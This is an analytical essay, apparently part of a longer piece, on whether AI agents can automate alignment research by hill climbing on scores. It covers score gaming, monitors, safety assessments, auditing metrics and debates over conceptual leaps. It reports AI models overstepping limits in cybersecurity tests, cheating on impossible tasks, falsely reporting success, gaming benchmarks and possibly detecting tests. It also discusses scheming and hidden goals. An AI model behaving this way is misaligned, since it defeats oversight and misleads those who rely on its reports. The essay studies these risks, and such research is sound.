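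The calculation can still mislead. Later methods tend to score higher, so a method and its successor may have similar scores only because they come from the same part of the run. Comparing each pair with unrelated methods from that part of the run would correct for this. The geometric mean also produces zeros, which would make some regions look flat, so analysing each benchmark separately would be better.

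A harder problem is that agents test the changes they expect to work, not a random sample. Szendro, Schenk and colleagues (2012), in *Quantitative analyses of empirical fitness landscapes*, found that the ruggedness of biological landscapes depended on whether researchers had studied helpful or harmful mutations. Filling the gaps with a statistical model can introduce another error. *Inferring fitness landscapes by regression produces biased estimates of epistasis* (2014) warns that a fitted landscape will typically look smoother than the real one.

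Missing neighbours can have the opposite effect and create false peaks. In *Fitness Landscape of Large Language Model-Assisted Automated Algorithm Search*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) mapped searches in which language models wrote and revised algorithms, treating each program and its revision as neighbours. They concluded that the landscapes were very rugged, with many local optima of similar quality. However, on the route-planning task where they compared language models, the average program had only about two to five recorded neighbours, so a program may look like a peak only because the search tried few ways to improve it.

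The shape also varied between tasks. When the task was to fit a formula to a growth curve, 98% of the programs were far from the best, and tiny changes often had large effects. On most of the route-planning and packing tasks, about 80% of the programs scored in the best fifth of the range. A measurement on one alignment failure would therefore not settle the question for the others.

Researchers can also test directly for the interactions that create local optima by trying two changes to a method separately and then together to see whether they help only as a pair. At three half-hour trials per pair, testing 50 pairs would take 75 hours on one chip. *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (2026), a review, warns that finding a few such interactions probably reveals little about how many peaks a landscape has.

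Comparing independent runs shows whether the peaks matter in practice. Cai and colleagues' repeated runs on one algorithm task scored an average of 72.6, with a standard deviation of only 0.1. On a task about finding the source of groundwater pollution, the average was 64.6 and the standard deviation was 18.1, so results varied widely between runs.

The August study contains some evidence of this kind. On deception, the main run closed 82% of the gap, and several runs averaged 85%. On sycophancy, Chen and colleagues report that repeated runs differed more than their test conditions did, with final scores for the conditions ranging from 17% to 29%. This could mean that sycophancy has a more rugged landscape for these agents, or only that its scores are noisier.

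Similar final scores don't prove that the landscape is smooth either. In *AutoScientists* (2026), three runs on training a small language model finished with almost identical error scores of 0.9777, 0.9795 and 0.9780. The runs may have found the best result available, or agents that search in the same way may have stopped at the same local optimum. Repeating the search with different AI models would help distinguish these explanations.

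## When the score is not the thing wanted

Hill climbing can fail because the search gets stuck or because the score doesn't measure what people want. If the search gets stuck, the score stops rising, so people can see that something is wrong. More attempts, more varied starting points or larger changes may then help. If the score measures the wrong thing, it keeps rising while the quality people want does not, so nothing looks wrong, and more attempts can make the result worse. People can't tell from a research log whether a rising score reflects better methods, because the log records scores and not true quality.

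### Picking the best of 150 scores

If scores contain random errors, the top score will usually be too high, even if nobody cheats. Suppose agents try 150 methods. The true quality of each is a random draw from the standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The test adds an error, which is a separate draw from the same curve:

score = true quality + error

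The scores vary more than the qualities, with a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 150 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.65, so the highest score averages about 2.65 × 1.41, or 3.7. Quality and error vary equally, so each accounts for half of the winning score on average, and the top-scoring method has an average quality of only about 1.9. The best of the 150 methods has an average quality of about 2.65, but it usually doesn't get the top score.

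The search has still worked, since an average method is worth 0. Testing each method several times and averaging the results would improve the search, because random errors tend to cancel out. But repeated testing doesn't help if the error for a given method is the same in every test. The table compares the two cases.

| Tests per method | Top score, random errors | Its true quality | Top score, shared error | Its true quality |
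|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7 | 1.9 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| 16 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 3.7 | 1.9 |

A model that can recognise a test is one possible source of shared error. It may behave well in every test and badly elsewhere, so repeating the tests would give the same wrong result.

A held-out benchmark removes only the errors that it doesn't share with the tests used in the search. Suppose the top scorer has a score of 3.7 and a true quality of 1.9, and random and shared errors each account for half of the error variance. It will score about 2.8 on the held-out benchmark, because the random error disappears but the shared error remains. A researcher who sees the score drop from 3.7 to 2.8 may think the problem is solved, even though the method's true quality is only 1.9. Held-out tests and audits are therefore most useful when they differ greatly from the tests the agents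 were climbing.

### When more search makes things worse

With errors like these, trying more methods still helps. The top scorer among 1,500 methods would be worth about 2.4 instead of 1.9. This changes if a few methods have very large errors. Suppose each method has a one in 150 chance of exploiting a flaw in the test, and such a method is worth 0 but scores 10. The table shows the average true quality of the top scorer, with and without a monitor that blocks nine in ten of these cheats.

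| Methods tried | No cheats | One in 150 cheats | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 150 | 1.9 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| 1,500 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 0.9 |

Without the monitor, a searcher who tries 1,500 methods is almost certain to find a cheat and choose it. The monitor helps a lot, but a tenfold increase in attempts cancels its effect. This is a form of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people aim for it. Cheap agents make long searches affordable, so the checks have to improve as the number of attempts grows.

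### From scores to a decision to deploy

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) are mainly worried about how a company decides whether to deploy a new AI agent, which is a larger decision than which training method to use. They imagine a company that uses one generation of AI agents, together with human researchers, to work out how to align the next. The research ends in an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the new agent is not scheming (strategically pursuing a hidden goal). If the probability is high enough, the company deploys the new agent, which then helps to assess its own successor.

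This plan could fail because the agents sabotage the research, or because nobody finds a way to align the next generation. Bowkis and colleagues set both possibilities aside. They argue that even honest agents could produce a convincing safety assessment that is badly wrong. Their argument has five main premises:

1. Judging whether an AI is safe involves fuzzy tasks, on which reasonable experts may disagree.
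2. Nobody can safely observe the behaviour that matters most, so researchers have to rely on proxies.
3. People make systematic errors on some of these tasks, and agents trained on human judgements will make errors that people miss.
4. Evidence from similar agents tends to be wrong in the same way.
5. A mistaken decision to deploy could do irreversible harm before anyone discovers the mistake.

Agents could be good at hill climbing even if the premise about fuzzy tasks is true. In an early stage of automation, agents optimise against metrics while people choose the metrics, decide how far the results generalise and combine the evidence. The 2026 experiments belong to this stage. Later, agents might invent the metrics and research programmes, while people review the work as a funding body reviews its grants. If an agent invented a flawed metric, the flaw would affect all the research that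 optimised for that metric.

A company could stop at the early stage and still benefit from agents that reduce measurable failures. The argument of Bowkis and colleagues applies fully only when people also rely on agents for the judgements, or treat a better score as proof that a model is safe.

### Behaviour that nobody can safely observe

Testing directly whether an AI would seize control of a power grid would require giving it the chance. Researchers instead use proxies such as honesty tests, warning signs in a model's internal activity, and "model organisms", which are models deliberately trained to misbehave.

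Held-out tests and audits improve these proxies and are good at catching methods that fit only one benchmark. But they can't show that a proxy predicts behaviour in untested situations. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that no settled methods exist for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training merely taught the models to game the benchmarks.

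One reply is that today's models already provide real feedback, because they sometimes cause real harm. This challenges the premises about observation and irreversible mistakes. In 2026, Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems in four incidents during cybersecurity tests. They had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Researchers did not need a proxy to discover these failures, and Anthropic was still able to change its practices to correct them.

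But people first have to notice the feedback. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 test records. The search missed some tests with internet access, including one from January, which the company identified only in August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other incidents of similar severity.

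Researchers also have to interpret the score correctly. AISI deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access in a separate cybersecurity test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. Training may have improved the models, or they may have detected that they were in a test. A better score is consistent with both explanations, but only the first would be progress in alignment.

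Today's models may also be a poor guide to later ones. Bowkis and colleagues point out that current misalignment is often easy to catch, because models state their intentions in their written reasoning or deceive people in obvious ways. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay first written for colleagues at Anthropic, evhub (2025) considers most current language models fairly well aligned but remains very worried about future ones. Real incidents therefore weaken the premise about observation for today's models, but weaken it much less for models that could hide their intentions or do irreversible damage.

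### Errors that reviewers miss

Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. It is hard to write down exactly what makes a picture a picture of a bus, but people can reliably tell whether an agent has labelled one correctly. On other tasks, human judgement is systematically wrong. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, a substance supposed to carry light waves. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that it existed, despite a lack of evidence.

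Training agents on human approval can hide such errors. Suppose an agent's research contains 100 mistakes, and reviewers would notice 80 of them. Training that penalises the noticed mistakes might remove all 80. The next review would then find nothing wrong, because reviewers miss the remaining 20. The research would have improved, but it would look better than it is.

Agents may also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. An agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. A human researcher is unlikely to do this, so a reviewer may not check for it. Reviewers will also have less time for each result if agents produce far more research. Some solutions for very capable AI may also depend on arguments that people can't follow.

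Agents already make serious errors on hard tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests that used impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat in 45% of cases, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29%. These results show that agents can misreport their work, but they don't show that reviewers would miss it, because the test designers knew the tasks were impossible and could easily identify false reports.

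Better oversight is the most direct reply to the premise about human judgement. In a debate, for example, two AI agents argue about a result until their disagreement narrows to one point that a person can check. Other proposals break a difficult question into easier ones. Bowkis and colleagues think these methods could help, but that some of the smaller questions will still be fuzzy, such as how relevant an experiment on a model organism is to a particular new agent. Splitting a question is worthwhile if people judge the parts more accurately than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true in alignment research.

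Developers could also train agents on tasks that are easy to check and hope that the skill carries over to tasks that are harder to check. For example, they could train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, then ask it to design a better test. If the existing tests don't measure honesty reliably, the agent may become very good at predicting something other than honesty.

Researchers can test proposals for better oversight on questions with known answers. A non-expert could supervise agents on a task that an expert can grade, or agents could work on a research project that people finished after the agents' training data ended. Such experiments would replace some argument with measurement, though they could not include questions that no expert can answer.

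Cotra suggests another remedy: publishing much more of the evidence about risk. Outside scientists could then form their own views instead of trusting a company or its evaluators. They would gain less than company employees from faster development, and they might notice errors that people inside the industry share.

### Ten papers that share one assumption

Even correct papers can lead to a wrong conclusion if people wrongly treat them as independent. Bowkis and colleagues describe ten papers by the same generation of agents, each providing evidence that the next agent is not scheming. All ten rely on the persona selection model, a theory about why AI assistants behave like humans, to understand the agent. If the theory is wrong, the evidence in all ten may be invalid.

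They give no figures, but some simple assumptions show how much this matters:

- Before reading any papers, a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent is scheming.
- If the theory is right, a safe agent has a 90% chance of producing a reassuring result in each paper, and a scheming agent has a 30% chance.
- If the theory is wrong, both kinds of agent have a 90% chance, so the result reveals nothing.
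- There is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong.

For a single paper, a scheming agent's chance of producing a reassuring result is 0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 90%, or 36%. A safe agent's chance is 90%, which is 2.5 times as high. If ten papers rested on ten unrelated theories, each with a 10% chance of being wrong, ten reassuring results would multiply the odds of safety by 2.5¹⁰, or about 9,500. If all ten rest on the same theory, the odds can never improve by more than a factor of ten, because there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and a scheming agent is as likely as a safe one to produce reassuring results.

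| Reassuring papers | Chance of scheming, unrelated theories | Chance of scheming, one shared theory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 29% |
| 3 | 6% | 12% |
| 5 | 1% | 9.4% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 9.1% |

After five papers, an automated system that produced another hundred of the same kind would achieve almost nothing. Testing the theory would help much more. If testing reduced the chance that the theory was wrong from 10% to 1%, the chance of scheming would fall to about 1%.

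People may not know which assumptions the papers share. Agents can inherit the same errors from their training, and human reviewers can share biases too. Both can also use the same techniques. Papers can be linked as a group even if no two of them are linked as a pair. The links can also change suddenly. If a new agent learns to influence its own training, every paper that ruled this out becomes unreliable at once.

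A reader could rely on a few key papers instead, but someone has to choose them, and an agent that chooses badly would introduce a new error. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent run a small set of new experiments that summarise what a large body of research has found. Researchers could grade the summary by testing how well a separate agent predicts the original papers' conclusions from it. People would have less to check, though even a good summary would repeat the research's mistakes.

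One reply to the premises about human judgement and correlated evidence is that human research has the same faults, as the history of the aether shows. Bowkis and colleagues accept this, but they expect agents' errors to be harder to find and more closely correlated. They give plausible reasons but do not measure how human and automated research compare. Agents also have advantages that could offset some of the difference, since they can keep a complete log of their work and other agents can read all of it, as Chen and colleagues' monitor did with 1,601 attempts.

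Using models from several companies might make the agents' errors less alike. The errors still wouldn't be independent, because those models learn from much of the same text, and using different models wouldn't help if people gave all of them the same flawed test.

### Mistakes that research cannot correct in time

Science often recovers from poor judgement because researchers keep testing its conclusions. Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiments and Einstein's 1905 special theory of relativity eventually led physicists to abandon the aether. Bowkis and colleagues note that this kind of correction works well when hypotheses are easy to test, as in physics, and less well in fields such as psychology. In alignment, a company might deploy a dangerous AI because of a mistaken safety assessment, and the AI could do catastrophic harm before anyone found the error.

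The risk also builds up over generations. Suppose each generation's safety assessment has an independent 1% chance of leading to a disastrous deployment. Over 20 generations, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. An assessment reliable enough for one decision may not be reliable enough for a process that repeats it many times.

However, deployment isn't always a single irreversible step. A company can limit what an agent may do, monitor it and withdraw it if it misbehaves. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, accordingly treats reversible and irreversible threats separately. The more harm people can stop or repair, the weaker the premise about irreversible mistakes becomes. But people have to notice the harm in time, and a capable, scheming AI would have a reason to behave well until people gave it more power.

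### Anthropic's risk report

The same risk report is a real example of an overall safety assessment. It is 186 pages long and raises Anthropic's estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on ai.rud.is.

Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the expected harm from misalignment it knows about is low. It also considers it "very unlikely" that the models have severe misalignment that affects their behaviour generally and that nobody has found. Four lines of evidence support that judgement:

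- experience with earlier Anthropic models
- experience with training processes deliberately designed to produce misaligned models
- an examination of how Anthropic trained the models in question
- an assessment of the models' alignment

Anthropic rates undiscovered misalignment of this kind as "unlikely" on two of these lines and "somewhat unlikely" on the other two. Combining them into "very unlikely" is reasonable if they are at least partly independent, but some errors could affect more than one line. For example, if models often recognise tests, the assessment of the new models could miss misalignment, and so could the earlier tests that made previous models look safe. Anthropic lists this possibility among the limitations of its argument.

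METR reviewed the misalignment argument in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because the safeguards or alignment training were good enough. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

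A conclusion that depends on models having limited capabilities becomes weaker with each more capable model. If automated researchers had raised the scores on every alignment benchmark in the report, they might have reduced the risk, but they would not have shown that the benchmarks could detect dangerous misalignment. The lack of such evidence was the main weakness METR had found.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. Examples missing from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This supports Cotra's case for publishing more, because someone who read only the public version would have been too reassured.

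Greater access doesn't always settle such questions. METR had a large amount of confidential data when it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both the evaluators and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

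## Whether alignment needs conceptual leaps

Many sceptics accept that agents can raise scores but doubt that this will solve the hardest part of alignment. They think that part needs a conceptual leap, meaning an advance that changes how people describe a problem or measure success. But people also use "leap" for solutions that are merely very different from earlier ones, and hill climbing is much more likely to find those.

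### Three kinds of leap

On an idea landscape, each kind of leap changes something different:

- A distant move goes to a faraway point on the existing map. The AI proofs about exotic spheres were probably moves of this kind, because they mainly combined and extended known tools.
- A new description redraws the map. It can bring distant solutions close together, as it did when the bicycle designer began to ask whether the chain and cogs matched. It can also add solutions that nobody could state before.
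- A new measure of success changes the heights. It can also turn a problem that people could only argue about into one with a score.

Hill climbing works best for distant moves, because the score shows whether a move helped. An agent can also try a new description and keep it if the score rises, but the benefit may not appear until after the agent has to decide. A new measure of success is the hardest case, because a loop needs a measure before it can start and can't use that measure to judge its replacement.

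Special relativity was mainly a new description of physics whose central equations Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré already had by 1905. In their theory, moving through the aether shrinks objects and slows clocks by just enough to hide the motion. Einstein derived the same equations by assuming that the laws of physics are the same for everyone who is moving steadily, and that they all measure the same speed of light. Both theories predict that a clock moving at 60% of the speed of light runs at √(1 − 0.6²), or 80%, of its normal rate. The theories would have tied if scored by their fit to experiments, so a program that kept only improvements in that score would have discarded Einstein's version. Its main advantage appeared later, when Einstein built general relativity on it and explained a small drift in Mercury's orbit that had puzzled astronomers for decades.

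The discovery of natural selection involved all three kinds of leap. Breeders knew that animals vary and pass on their differences, and Thomas Malthus had argued that human populations tend to outgrow their food supply. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both read Malthus and independently combined these ideas, which was a distant move. Their theory also described species in a new way, as varying populations with common ancestors instead of fixed types. It changed a measure of success too, because Darwin expected biologists to judge a classification by how well it matched ancestry.

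The weak-to-strong task is a much smaller example. In 2023, Burns and colleagues mostly used ordinary training methods. Their main contribution was to describe a problem about future AI in terms of two existing models and to define a score for it. Three years later, agents raised that score far above the human baseline, but people had already done the conceptual work.

| Advance | Distant move | New description | New measure | What an existing score would have shown |
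|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special relativity | Small, as the equations existed | Yes | No | A tie with the older theory |
| Natural selection | Yes | Yes | Partly | Little, as biologists had no agreed score |
| Weak-to-strong task | No | Yes | Yes | Nothing, as the task introduced the score |

None of these advances would have stood out on a score that existed at the time. But they are hand-picked successes, so they don't show how often research needs such a leap. The weak-to-strong task also shows that a conceptual advance can be modest. Alignment might need a breakthrough on the scale of Einstein's or just a few dozen well-designed experiments.

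### The sceptical argument

The case against relying on automated hill climbing has four steps:

1. The hardest part of alignment cannot yet be stated as a score.
2. Stating it as a score would take new concepts.
3. Scored iteration does not produce new concepts.
4. Automation will therefore speed up the easier part of alignment and miss the rest.

The conclusion also depends on the assumption that automated research will consist mainly of scored iteration. If agents become good at other kinds of research, the conclusion could be false even if the first three steps are all true.

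### Whether the hardest part can have a score

Many researchers think the hardest part of alignment is knowing whether an AI far more capable than people would take over if it had a real chance. Nobody can safely test this, so any answer depends on judgements that Bowkis and colleagues call fuzzy.

Carlsmith agrees that the test is off limits but doesn't think this makes experiments inadequate. People often predict behaviour in situations they have never tested. For example, Carlsmith doesn't have to hand his acquaintance Bob a butcher's knife to be confident that Bob won't stab him with it. The comparison works only if Bob hasn't been faking his good behaviour, and Carlsmith considers AIs that subvert their tests a crucial problem.

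Carlsmith also answers the related worry that experiments on weaker models can't be enough because each new level of capability brings new problems. He replies that researchers could study the more capable model itself, as long as it couldn't take over immediately. He expects that a superintelligence would be much easier to contain if people only examined its internal workings and didn't ask it to do anything.

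Researchers who keep changing a model until a test stops finding a problem may only have hidden the problem. Carlsmith accepts this danger but thinks it depends on how they use the test. Training a model against a lie detector puts direct pressure on the model to fool the detector, much more than using the detector only to check the finished model. Automated hill climbing falls somewhere between the two, because the agents use the score to choose among hundreds of methods but don't train on it directly.

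Marks (2025), in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, proposed a score for one part of alignment research, auditing, which means investigating a model for worrying behaviour or hidden goals. To compare auditing tools, researchers train a model to have a hidden flaw, let AI agents investigate it many times with each set of tools, and record how often they find the flaw. In Anthropic's tests, the tools that seemed to help most were those that search the training data by meaning and interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity. Marks suggested that an auditing researcher's job is to build tools that raise the agents' success rate on a standard set of test models.

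Researchers who design AI architectures or make training faster already have numbers like this. Marks thinks that without them, newcomers to alignment don't know what to work on, nobody can tell which lines of research are making progress, and a small group of prominent people decides what counts as important.

The proposal needed a lot of groundwork. In August 2025 there was only one good test model for open-ended audits, so the researchers had to use it both to develop their agents and to test them. Building it had taken the equivalent of 8 to 12 months of one person's work, though Marks thought another would take 1.5 to 3 months. A researcher who knows the model's flaw may also spoil an audit by accidentally hinting at it in the agent's instructions, since the right flaw is usually simple to confirm once an auditor suspects it.

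Marks also worried about tools that work only on planted flaws. He suggested testing the tools on flaws people had found in commercial models, such as the sycophancy that led OpenAI to withdraw a version of GPT-4o. He claimed only that the success rate had "the right shape" for a measure of progress. Even so, the proposal weakens the first step of the sceptical argument, because finding hidden goals is close to the core of the problem and researchers can score at least a version of it.

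### The dispute over "numbers-go-up" science

In a comment on Marks's post, the AI researcher Richard Ngo called "numbers-go-up science" an oxymoron. Ngo drew on the historian Thomas Kuhn, who distinguished normal science, which works within an accepted framework, from revolutionary science, which replaces the framework. In Ngo's view, great advances introduce new ways of describing the world that can't be compared numerically with the old ones. The bigger the advance, the harder it is to list beforehand the problems it should solve. For example, predicting which open questions in biology natural selection would answer was about as hard as coming up with the theory.

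Ngo therefore regards some of the problems on Marks's list as healthy. He thinks newcomers should be unsure what to work on, because the subject is confusing and their job is to understand misalignment better than anyone else does. He also thinks a bad metric is worse than none, because it misleads people. If physicists had chosen a number to optimise just after Galileo, Ngo thinks they would have missed most of the later progress, because they had no way of knowing which number to choose.

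Marks replied that solving a problem nobody else can solve is a great way to show that an insight is real. Physicists did this in 1945 when they detonated an atomic bomb, which released more energy per gram than earlier physicists would have thought possible. He also pointed out that Ngo's argument counts equally against giving researchers any concrete problem, whether or not their progress is scored numerically.

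After a further exchange, Marks said that Ngo was attacking a view Marks did not hold. He agreed that bad metrics are worse than none, and he didn't expect a general call for more metrics to go well. He was defending one metric, which he had reached after thinking hard about what auditing is and making several technical advances. He said that anyone who disagreed should explain what was wrong with that metric.

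Marks is right that a general argument about science can't show that a particular metric is bad. But his defence also supports part of the sceptical case, because experts had to understand auditing fairly well before anyone had a metric to optimise.

The proposal also assumes that researchers will use the number sensibly. Marks observed that people who work on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, could game their metrics but rarely do. That may not be true of agents. In the 2026 experiments, some agents reran unchanged methods to try to get a higher score by chance. A metric that works well for human researchers may need much stronger protection against gaming when agents optimise for it.

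### Why auditing may not improve in small steps

Fabien Roger, another commenter on Marks's post, expects progress in auditing to differ from progress in AI capabilities. Capabilities often improve by stacking tricks that each add a couple of percentage points, and a gain on one benchmark usually goes with gains on others. In auditing, Roger expects that a given method will often succeed nearly always or hardly ever on any one test model, and that a method that works on one model may fail on the next. He therefore thinks the most valuable work is to build test models on which every existing method fails, and then to find methods that clearly succeed on them.

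Researchers need many more audits to detect a small improvement than a large one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a new tool raises the success rate from 50% to 60%, at the usual 5% significance level, they would need nearly 400 audits with the tool and nearly 400 without it. If the tool raised the rate from 0% to 100%, four audits of each kind would be enough.

An average over many test models could hide the difference. Suppose there are 20 test models, and each new technique raises the success rate on exactly one of them from 0% to 100%. The average rises five points at a time, which looks like steady progress. But the score stays flat until an agent finds the next technique, so the agent can't tell from the score whether it is getting closer. The agents' records might still contain useful clues, such as an auditor briefly considering the right flaw.

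Roger could imagine auditing reaching a stage of small improvements once researchers knew the rough form of all the techniques, but he wasn't sure it ever would. He thought success might instead mean having one trick for each part of the problem. Marks agreed that building the test models is the hard part, but thought he probably took intermediate success rates more seriously than Roger did. He also defended using AI auditors, because researchers can run a fresh copy of an agent as often as they like, while a human auditor who has learned the answer can't repeat the test.

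Ryan Greenblatt found the proposal reasonable but worried that the test models would not resemble the AIs that concern him most. Current models are bad at hiding their aims, so simply probing their behaviour works very well. Greenblatt doesn't expect this to work on more dangerous AIs. If he is right, agents that improved their score would get better at auditing models that hide their aims badly. He also noted that a tool might greatly help an AI auditor by saving it effort but hardly help a human auditor, who could just work harder.

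Greenblatt's concern is a stronger objection to the proposal than Ngo's because it is about this metric in particular. It also partly supports the second step of the sceptical argument. To build a better test model, researchers need a good idea of how a capable AI would hide its goals, and they can't get one from the score.

### Whether a good score needs new concepts

People have built many dangerous and complicated machines without a philosophical breakthrough. Carlsmith asks how much rockets and nuclear reactors depended on conceptual research that nobody could check by experiment or formal proof. He agrees that making superintelligence safe will probably take deep understanding, including a lot of theoretical progress. But much of that progress may consist of ideas with testable predictions, so researchers can use experiments to sort the good ideas from the bad.

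Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it, so he doesn't count Einstein's work on relativity as conceptual research, even though it was a major conceptual breakthrough. Physicists could check relativity against experiments and mathematics, which isn't possible for most philosophy or long-range forecasting.

The history of special relativity complicates this. Experiments in 1905 could not distinguish Einstein's theory from the aether theory, so physicists who preferred Einstein's had to rely on judgement. Even if an idea can eventually be tested, someone may have to believe in it for ten years first, and alignment researchers may not have that long.

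An alignment MVP is an AI that can safely do alignment research as well as top human experts. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that building one won't require major conceptual advances that people can't test, but he assumes that safe superintelligence will. If he is right, the second step of the sceptical argument is false for an alignment MVP and probably true for safe superintelligence.

### Whether scored iteration can produce concepts

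The alignment researcher John Wentworth debated this with Carlsmith in comments on Carlsmith's essay. Some of the exchange appears in *All of johnswentworth's Comments + Replies*. Wentworth began by arguing that even ordinary science depends heavily on conceptual thinking.

Wentworth's example was the time nerve cells take to reabsorb chemical messengers after releasing them. Some sources gave about 1 millisecond and others about 10. Repeating the experiments wouldn't resolve the difference, because each method would reproduce its own result. He argued that the shorter figure measures how fast the chemical clears from the gap between two cells. The researchers had assumed that reabsorption clears it, but most of it drifts away. A scientist who avoided conceptual thinking might conclude only that biology is messy.

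Wentworth thinks such errors are common. His default assumption about experimental machine learning papers is that their authors "Are Not Measuring What They Think They Are Measuring". A hill-climbing agent could make the same mistake and still raise its score.

Carlsmith replied that someone could probably test Wentworth's explanation once an AI had proposed it. Developers could then reward AIs for insights that pass such tests. They would have a commercial reason to do so, because an AI that can't think conceptually won't be much use in biology or physics.

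Wentworth doubted that this would work for AIs at roughly human level. An extremely capable AI might find every insight that earned a reward, but a weaker one could miss many. When a researcher asks an AI whether a paper lacks an important idea, the researcher can usually check any idea the AI names. But if the AI finds nothing wrong, the researcher can't tell whether the paper is sound or the AI has missed something.

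Comparing different reviewers' lists of errors can help estimate how many they missed, though this only partly solves the problem. Suppose one reviewer finds 40 errors in a body of research, another finds 30, and 20 errors are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first one's errors, which suggests that they found about half of all the errors, so the estimated total is 60. The two reviewers found 50 different errors between them, so about ten remain. This assumes that the reviewers work independently and that all errors are equally easy to find. Two copies of the same AI would tend to find the same errors and miss the same ones. If 28 errors were on both lists, the reviewers would have found 42 different errors out of an estimated 43, and it would look as if only about one remained.

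Another commenter suggested that the AI might only need to meet an easier standard, such as mentioning the problems it clearly knows about or doing nearly as well as human researchers. The commenter added that developers could train heavily for useful insights and hope that this covers the important ones. Wentworth replied that this hope relies on an unverifiable assumption, and that heavy training of this kind already leads AIs to game their rewards.

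Carlsmith answered that the same difficulty exists outside alignment. A company that wants an AI to invent a better model architecture can check each proposal but can't know what the AI failed to think of. He wanted a reason to expect the difficulty to be worse in alignment than elsewhere, leaving aside AIs that withhold insights on purpose.

Wentworth roughly agreed. If heavy training with rewards doesn't make AIs good at conceptual work, he doesn't expect it to make them good at ordinary science either. In that case, developers would need very different training methods, and the resulting AIs might not resemble today's language models. Carlsmith accepted that this could undermine some of his assumptions. He still expected alignment to be harder to automate than other sciences, because some of its results are harder to evaluate.

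The exchange suggests that scored iteration happens both in the research loop, where an agent tries methods for a few days, and in the training that produced the agent, where developers reward it for solving many kinds of problem. The third step of the sceptical argument is most convincing when applied to the research loop. But an agent that learned to think conceptually in training could bring that ability to a research loop, even if the loop never rewarded it.

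Iteration can also produce findings that lead to a conceptual leap. Physicists arrived at the equations of special relativity partly by repeatedly adjusting the aether theory to fit new measurements, and Einstein then explained why the equations held. Automated experiments could similarly reveal regularities and failures that call for a new concept, whether a person or an AI thinks of it. However, agents have so far been much better at refining and combining ideas than at inventing training methods, so there is little direct evidence that they can come up with such a concept themselves.

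### Whether automation would leave the hard part behind

If agents are best at problems with scores, they may pull the whole field towards those problems. Wentworth argues in *The Field of AI Alignment* that human researchers have already drifted this way. The essay compares them to a drunk who loses his keys in a park but looks for them under a streetlight, because that is where he can see.

The essay's main explanation is selection. In its example, Alice studies how to get an AI to report what it really knows, realises she is making no progress, and moves to another subject. Bob studies debate between AIs and soon has small but tangible results. He keeps going and funders keep paying him, whether or not his results matter.

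This can happen even if nobody prefers easy problems. Suppose 50 people start on hard problems and 50 on easy ones. Each year, 90% of those with results continue, but only half of those without results do. If only the easy problems produce results, after three years about 36 people will still be working on easy problems and about six on hard ones, so about 85% of the field will be doing easy research. Wentworth acknowledges that the easy problems could still be the right ones, because the selection doesn't depend on their value.

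He also thinks people flinch from hard problems. Carol, another imaginary newcomer, notices that an AI could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. She briefly wonders whether any method could work without reliable sensors, sees nowhere to start, and goes back to easier work. Afterwards she justifies this choice, for example by saying that future AIs will solve the harder version.

Two later reviewers of the essay disagreed about it. One thought much of this supposed drift was sensible, because people should work where they can make progress, and objected to attributing other researchers' views to psychological failings. The other found the account of flinching insightful but doubted that alignment researchers should always aim at one big problem. This reviewer thought people with good judgement can do great work by following their curiosity.

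A hill-climbing loop selects even more strictly than a funder, because it can drop an idea after half an hour. But agents have no careers to protect, so people could assign them to a hard problem and pay for months of failed attempts. It would be hard to tell whether those attempts were getting closer to a solution.

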